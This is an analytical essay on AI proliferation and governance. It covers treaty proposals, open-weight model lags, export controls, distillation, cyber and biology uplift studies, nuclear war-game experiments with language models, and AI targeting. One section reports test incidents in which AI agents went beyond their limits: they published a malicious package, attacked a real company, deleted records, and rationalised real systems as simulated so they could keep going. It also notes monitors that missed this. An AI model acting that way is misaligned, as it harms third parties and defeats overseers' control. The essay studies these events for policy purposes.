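*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements and recommends a milder one. Most of the proposals it reviews set a threshold for training compute, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100 GPUs could pass the lowest threshold in less than a day, so it would affect many university laboratories, while the highest would affect only large developers.

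Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, set the threshold. Public testers would examine each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings if necessary. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

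This is close to careful management with legal force. Governments could start parts of it immediately, such as security audits and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. It also doesn't ban research, but the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient.

The weakness of Scholefield and colleagues' proposal is its rule for when to pause development. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but require a pause only when an institute determines that it is unacceptable. Often an institute will be unable to determine either. They cite the British institute's admission that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If doubt is enough to stop development, the treaty could become almost as strict as MIRI's. If development continues until someone proves that a model is dangerous, the treaty may change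 little. The proposal needs a rule for doubtful cases, which MIRI's draft does have.

### Outsiders and the use of force

MIRI acknowledges that companies outside either treaty could undercut competitors who pay to comply, and that companies in countries considering membership would lobby against joining. Researchers might also move abroad, and even a few could make a large difference to a small programme.

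MIRI proposes to penalize countries that stay out. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and chipmaking machines, and ban imports of their AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Denying chips is a convincing way to deal with most outsiders, because American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines TSMC uses. An outsider could hardly replace that supply chain if the United States, China and their close allies all joined.

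A binding prohibition works much less well if one of the two leading powers stays out. MIRI estimates that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The draft agreement therefore gives the United States and China control through an executive council that decides unanimously. They would be its first members, and perhaps its only ones. In the earlier version, the council had 15 states and mostly decided by majority. The change makes the agreement more attractive to Washington and Beijing, but other countries that joined would have to obey rules they could not amend. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has lost legitimacy because of a similar inequality.

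If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. These measures would apply to countries that never signed and to those that withdrew. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued in 2023 that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

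MIRI replies that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that the agreement would first give them inspections and a way to settle disputes. An attacker would have to publicly explain its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. These rules would probably make an attack by one member on another less likely to start a war. But a country that never joined has not agreed to them and would likely treat an airstrike on its territory as an act of war.

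MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can deal with states that seek forbidden technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and MIRI says superintelligence must not be built even once, so North Korea is a failure by MIRI's own standard. MIRI also has no good answer for a violation by the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and either could presumably block a council decision against itself. MIRI concedes that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between the risk of letting it continue and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

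## How fast advanced AI spreads, and what slows it

A halt, a lead or a head start for defenders is worth a great deal if everyone else takes years to catch up, but little if they take only weeks. The first disagreement about proliferation is therefore a factual one, about how long catching up takes. In late 2026, it takes months for general-purpose models, though the number of months varies by skill and export controls explain only part of the delay.

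### The gap between closed and open models

Researchers usually compare the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models from different years on a single index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

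A lag measured this way grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag have built up since. Earlier lags at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, with no steady trend. Epoch AI's general index gives similar results. The organisation's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

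In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures this with a version of Epoch AI's index made up of security tests. The top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

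Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models four months older, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind. It also cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

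Raschka and Epoch AI seem to differ mostly because of the skill being measured. They also looked at different open models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October, but that can't be the main reason, because the same model's lag differs by skill. When Kimi's weights came out, it was about two months behind closed models on a general index and about five months behind at hacking. The hacking figure is based on AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared Kimi on three simulated networks with a closed model that Anthropic released in June.

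The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* tracks the gap over time on 17 benchmarks. In its latest figures, open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions, likely because developers can train towards questions they have seen. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. But Raschka leaves out models that companies have built and not released, so a leader's real advantage may be longer than any of these figures. Three months is best treated as the low end of a range.

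### What a lag of months is worth

The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

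Suppose open models follow the same path some months later. A closed model's horizon is then 2^(lag ÷ 3.6) times as long as an open one's, with the lag in months:

| Lag | Closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of | Open model's horizon, if the best closed model reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | about 15 hours |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | about 8 hours |

This is only an illustration. It applies lags from a general index and a hacking index to a different measure, METR's software tasks. It also assumes that the pace of doubling held steady throughout the lag and that open models improve as fast as closed ones.

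Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides a rough check, since it fits METR's data directly. It finds a lag of about 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74. That ratio is based on a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which is slower than METR's newer pace. At METR's pace, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If that is right, the lag is shrinking and no single ratio will hold for long.

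The ratios are more reliable than the hours, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives ratios of 1.7 to 1.9 for the shorter lag and 3.1 to 4.0 for the longer one.

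It is harder to say whether 1.8 times is a large advantage. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that real work is messier than any benchmark. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the chart would predict. If he is right, being three months behind matters less in office work or military planning than it does on a benchmark.

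When AI progress speeds up, a constant lag of three months becomes a bigger lead in ability. This helps explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same lag. Those who want to stay ahead welcome the bigger lead, while defenders who rely on those three months have to prepare for a larger increase in ability in the same amount of time.

### Six routes, and which ones export controls reach

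Capability gets from one holder to another by several routes at once. Export controls were designed for hardware, and they cover the routes unevenly:

| Route | What export controls reach |
|---|---|
| Independent training | Chips and chipmaking machines, but hardly the methods |
| Open release | Nothing, once the weights are public |
| Distillation | Very little, since the customer receives only answers |
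| Theft of weights | Not the theft, though the thief still needs chips to run the copy |
| Smuggled chips | All of it on paper, so the problem is enforcement |
| Rented compute abroad | Large rentals to companies based in China, since November 2026 |

**Independent training** should favour whoever has the most chips. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the total capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

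But a follower needs less computing power than the leader did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability level falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If its methods improve at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about two years at the slow end and about seven months at the fast end. The general gap of three or four months is shorter than either. The comparison is crude, because a country's share of the world's chips does not determine the size of its largest training run, but it suggests that followers rely on more than their own chips and ideas.

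**Open release** is the fastest way for advanced AI to spread, once a developer chooses it. It also makes the capability cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model did not get as far. People without a server have to wait longer, for models small enough to run on consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

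**Distillation** has drawn the most heated accusations and involves the largest figures. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). That month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, says that they reach American models through proxies and shared subscriptions, and calls distillation the core of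 their development strategy.

That last claim is important for policy, but the published numbers don't establish it. They are counts of questions and answers, not measures of the ability a model gained from them. The rise from 16 million to 200 million may partly reflect better detection, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. Distillation happens on a large scale and probably shortens the gap, but nobody outside the companies can yet say by how much.

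Distillation also has a built-in delay, because developers can't distil a model until they can query it. This may be one reason for the longer gap in hacking ability, since Anthropic let only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview in April.

**Theft of weights** is the hardest route to count, since the victim keeps its copy and may never notice. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes around a day to send over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. A thief would also skip training, the most expensive step, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier model, while running the model takes a cluster of only a few. These facts explain why Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour denial, still doubt that American companies could keep their secrets from a superpower. Chip controls would limit how many copies a thief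 could run, but one copy is enough for some purposes.

**Smuggled chips** may supply about a third of China's computing power. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is well above the number Barnett gives for a frontier training run. However, smuggling presumably scatters the chips among many buyers, and a developer needs them in one place or a way to train across several sites. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across sites, which makes scattered chips more useful every year.

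**Rented compute** came under an American licensing rule only in November, too recently to have affected any model now on the market. The rule treats renting as a loophole, but Barnett wants governments to encourage remote access and discourage direct sales to small buyers, because rented chips stay in a few large data centres where officials can find them. Restricting rentals makes sense for a government trying to deny China computing power, while favouring rentals over sales makes sense for one trying to keep track of the world's chips.

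### Battlefield systems take another path

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks the use of AI tools in fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East has strengthened the case for military AI in both Washington and Beijing. She says armed forces want AI to improve intelligence analysis, recommend targets, let vehicles steer themselves and find targets, and help with routine office work. Israel, for example, reportedly used software to suggest targets in Gaza.

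War spreads autonomous weapons by showing others what works. But an army that wants to field drones that find their own targets still needs airframes, sensors, explosives, suitable training data and crews who know how to use them. It gets these through arms deals, domestic factories and experience at the front, all of which take longer than downloading software.

Controls on data-centre chips probably do little to slow the spread of programs that recognise vehicles from a small aircraft, because these have to run on whatever the aircraft can carry and so need far less computing power than a general-purpose model. Software that suggests targets runs in a command post and could be built on an open-weight model, so it might spread almost as fast as those models do.

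It is also much harder to tell who has caught up in AI weapons than in language models. A tester can give two language models the same tests and work out when one matched the other. For a weapon, outsiders mostly have footage, wreckage and the makers' claims, which show that somebody used it but often not how much the software did.

### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Barnett's main concern in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, is whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to, rather than how long anyone's lead will last. Barnett works at MIRI and has in mind the kind of restraint MIRI proposes, built around a cap on training compute.

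The cap works only while dangerous models need large clusters to train. Once someone has trained such a model, restraint gets much harder, even if the developer never releases it. Governments would have to watch everyone able to run the model, which means looking for clusters of a few chips instead of tens of thousands. Deleting the model would not solve this, because developers routinely make many copies during training and cannot prove to a rival state that all of them are gone.

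Barnett describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option, and judges how easily each could be undone:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods that need less compute; new kinds of AI that make the cap irrelevant; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that runs and copies itself without people |
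| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; chip production spreading to more places; training across scattered computers; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Waiting until governments agree is riskier than commonly assumed, because the political obstacles are mostly reversible but the technical ones mostly are not. A government that refuses inspections today can change its mind after a frightening accident, but by then the chips may be in too many places to count. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the absolute number in smaller countries is growing quickly. That number matters more than their share, because a cap can be evaded if enough chips are unaccounted for to train one dangerous model.

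Barnett recommends steps that fall well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require that new ones work only if their location is verified, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report what their models can do. He also thinks the United States and China should exchange information about large data centres.

He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, and he concludes that governments should act early. But this argument can always justify another restriction, because if no one can recognise the point of no return, it is never clear that the existing restrictions are enough. His reversibility ratings are also judgements rather than measurements.

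His proposals would also burden some countries more than he suggests. After the shutdown of June 2026, middle powers fear the concentration of chips in a few large companies' data centres, and a country told to rent chips instead of buying them will want to know who can cut off its access. His best proposals would be useful even if no government ever imposed a halt. Knowing where the chips are would help against smuggling, and reports on capabilities would help defenders know what to expect.

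### How to tell whether controls buy useful time

A gap is not evidence that export controls created it. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet its best open-weight model is still about three months behind Moonshot's. The open-weight gap therefore depends on who publishes and how good a model they are willing to give away, as well as on who has chips.

A fairer test would compare the best Chinese and American models, including unpublished ones, on private questions and track the gap as the rules change. The rules changed twice in 2026, when Washington loosened limits on chip sales to China in January and tightened limits on chip rentals in November. If computing power is what holds Chinese developers back, they should fall behind their earlier trend after the rental rule takes hold, while open-weight developers with unrestricted chips should not. If both groups keep pace,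 either chips were not the limit or smuggling made up the loss. Distillation could be tested by checking whether the gap widens after American companies close many fraudulent accounts.

Delaying the spread of a capability is useful only if someone uses the extra time. The clearest example so far comes from a company restricting its own model, not from an export control. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders from April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the real delay may have been a little longer. In the meantime, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

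Finding software flaws has been easier than fixing them, since few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger have a recorded fix. Measuring the share of serious flaws already repaired on users' machines on the day an open-weight model becomes able to exploit them would settle the argument over delay. Delay is worthwhile if each extra month raises that share, but if the share barely moves, a longer delay would mostly add to the list of flaws maintainers have to fix.

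## What harm follows from spread and from hasty deployment

Delaying the spread of a model can only prevent harm that comes from more people having it, such as a criminal downloading a capable model and misusing it. A company that gives an undertested model access to the internet can do damage even if nobody else gets a copy. Lists of AI's dangers often group these harms together, even though export controls do nothing about the careless company and careful testing by developers does little about a criminal whose copy has had its safeguards removed.

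A rough way to sort the harms is to ask whether they would still happen if nobody new got the technology:

| Harm | Without new holders? | What mainly reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Less often | Restricting access; repairing software |
| Biological weapons made with AI's help | Probably less often | Restricting access; screening DNA orders; vaccines |
| Models breaking into real systems during tests | Yes | Isolating and monitoring the tests |
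| Bad advice to leaders in a crisis | Yes, though fewer governments would receive it | Testing the advice; leaving time to check it |
| Strikes on the wrong people | Yes, by armed forces that already have the software | Testing before use; proper human review |

Misuse of paid services falls between the two causes. The attacker is new, but the provider chose the safeguards and can close the account.

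### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, according to Smith (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show that attackers use advanced models, but not how much damage the models add, and a provider can only report the misuse it catches on its own service.

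Clubic reported that the number of recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck also counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers were using 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. If AI were mainly helping attackers find flaws before defenders did, that share should have risen.

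So far, AI seems to have led to many more known software flaws than successful attacks. But the number of exploited flaws rises with the total, and evidence of exploitation arrives late, so recent flaws look safer than they are. Someone who uses AI to write convincing scam emails may not need a software flaw.

The biggest reason for caution about VulnCheck's figures is that they end in June, before GLM-5.3 gave everyone hacking abilities close to those of Claude Mythos Preview. The counts for the first half of 2027 will be a much better test of what happens when such abilities spread.

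### Biological weapons

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to leading AI models without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

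Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

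The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed. Models working alone often did better than the novices with AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the sample was small, and only ten people did all the written problems.

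The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it by hand. Researchers disagree about how long the need for practical skill will hold attackers back. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb. The example is a fair warning against complacency, but making explosives is different from making viruses, and almost everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at the practical work, with or without AI.

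Real attackers might have more than eight weeks, or some training. Neither trial tested trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design tools, which opens those tools to more people and lets experts try far more designs. Both trials also used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models catch up quickly, so anyone can probably now download one at least that capable.

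The evidence justifies screening DNA orders and testing models before release, since both cost little compared with an epidemic, but it is too weak to show how many attacks restricting general-purpose models would prevent.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Spread played no part in the best-documented accidents of 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems while undergoing tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions told it that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the tests and a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what followed:

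- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
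- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later decided it had trusted those descriptions too much. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals of their own.

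The revised diagnosis is more worrying, because closing an internet connection does not make a model less reckless. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated behaviour this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating that the environment was simulated.

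The problem can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

Meta and Google confirmed similar accidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later disclosed a pause of several weeks. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to review the breach, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a high score, not following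 a longer-term plan. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

These accidents happened during tests, which complicates the usual advice to test more. Testing a model that can hack requires a sealed environment and a monitor that can stop the model. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

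### How AI could worsen a crisis between states

Armed forces want AI partly because it shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it. If two rivals both speed up, each has less time to check whether a warning is false, and more reason to fear that it will lose the chance to respond if it waits. China raised this danger in a 2021 position paper on military AI, warning of strategic miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan).

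AI advice can be wrong even when it isn't fast. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that chatbots already advise human strategists. An official who is short of time may accept what the software recommends. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that people could come to rely on such advice until the model is effectively in charge.

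Both problems are more serious in nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with a wider military network in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have affirmed this jointly. These promises cover the decision but not the warnings and options a leader uses to make it.

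AI could also start a crisis without giving any advice, if a state attacked a rival that it believed was close to a breakthrough.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied bad advice from language models by putting the models into war games. In each run of Rivera and colleagues' 2024 experiment, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, but nuclear strikes were rare.

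*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', with no significant difference on about half of the 21 possible actions. But the models could be more aggressive. They also played much the same way whether told to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", so they are poor stand-ins for particular leaders. All these models are now long out of date.

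In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

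The rules of the game account for some of this. To represent accidents, the software had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more escalatory one, but never with a milder one. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

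Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

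Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because each of Payne's games involved many choices, about 31 counting both players. If every choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in Jensen and colleagues' test, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981³¹, or about 45%. Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per choice. This calculation assumes the choices are independent, which they are not, since one side's escalation provokes the other's. It still shows that a model that looks restrained on single questions could be dangerous over a long crisis.

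#### Whether the models or the games are to blame

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these games as evidence about human crises. They argue that the games show how language models behave, whereas war games are meant to study human judgement. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which dwells on threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that abstract simulations offer only limited insight into how real crises escalate.

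League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation in AI war games comes more from the design of the games than from the models. In their own war game, two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when they gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which feature mattered.

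If they are right, Payne's 95% is not a fixed property of the models. But this offers little reassurance, because a government that asks a model for advice in a crisis will usually have an objective.

Small changes in how people set up the models also affect how much they escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small open-weight model. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such uses are premature. However, a similarly small change could presumably increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models became more escalatory when the scenario was framed around coercion.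 In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where only the language differed between versions of the final round, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Inconsistency is the best reason not to rely on these models in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This finding does not depend on knowing the right answer or on how closely the game resembles a real war.

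Governments that already have AI advisers can test them for inconsistent answers now, by asking the same question many times and in different words before anyone relies on the answers. Denying models to other countries would not make those answers more consistent. Spread still matters because the same model may advise different governments differently. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

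### AI in targeting

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. The American Project Maven analyses drone images and video and can pick out possible targets. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have also built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes how to carry out a strike.

The most detailed public account of error and human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10% were wrong. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants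 and said that analysts examine every target independently.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch hardly any of those mistakes. Review works only if the reviewer has evidence that the software did not use and enough time to consider it.

The account does not show whether human analysts working without the software would have made fewer mistakes per target. But they would almost certainly have produced a much shorter list, and at the same error rate, a list ten times as long wrongly includes ten times as many people.

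## Whether restraint is in rival states' interest

A government that spends an extra year testing its targeting software, or slows the training of a dangerous model, may prevent some of these harms but may also give its rival a year's head start. Bessent ruled out an American pause because he expected China to continue, while Anthropic wanted someone to find out whether China would. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show which facts would prove either right.

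### Two states and one choice

Suppose two states must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between restraining their AI development and racing. The first number in each cell is what State A gets and the second is what State B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two rival states does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both restrained. Suppose state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining if state B restrains, and 1 by racing and 0 by restraining if B races. If B faces the same payoffs, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) identifies this dilemma in military AI, where both countries would be safer with restraint but each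 speeds up for fear of the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a single-round model of the United States and China and finds a harsher outcome, in which they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

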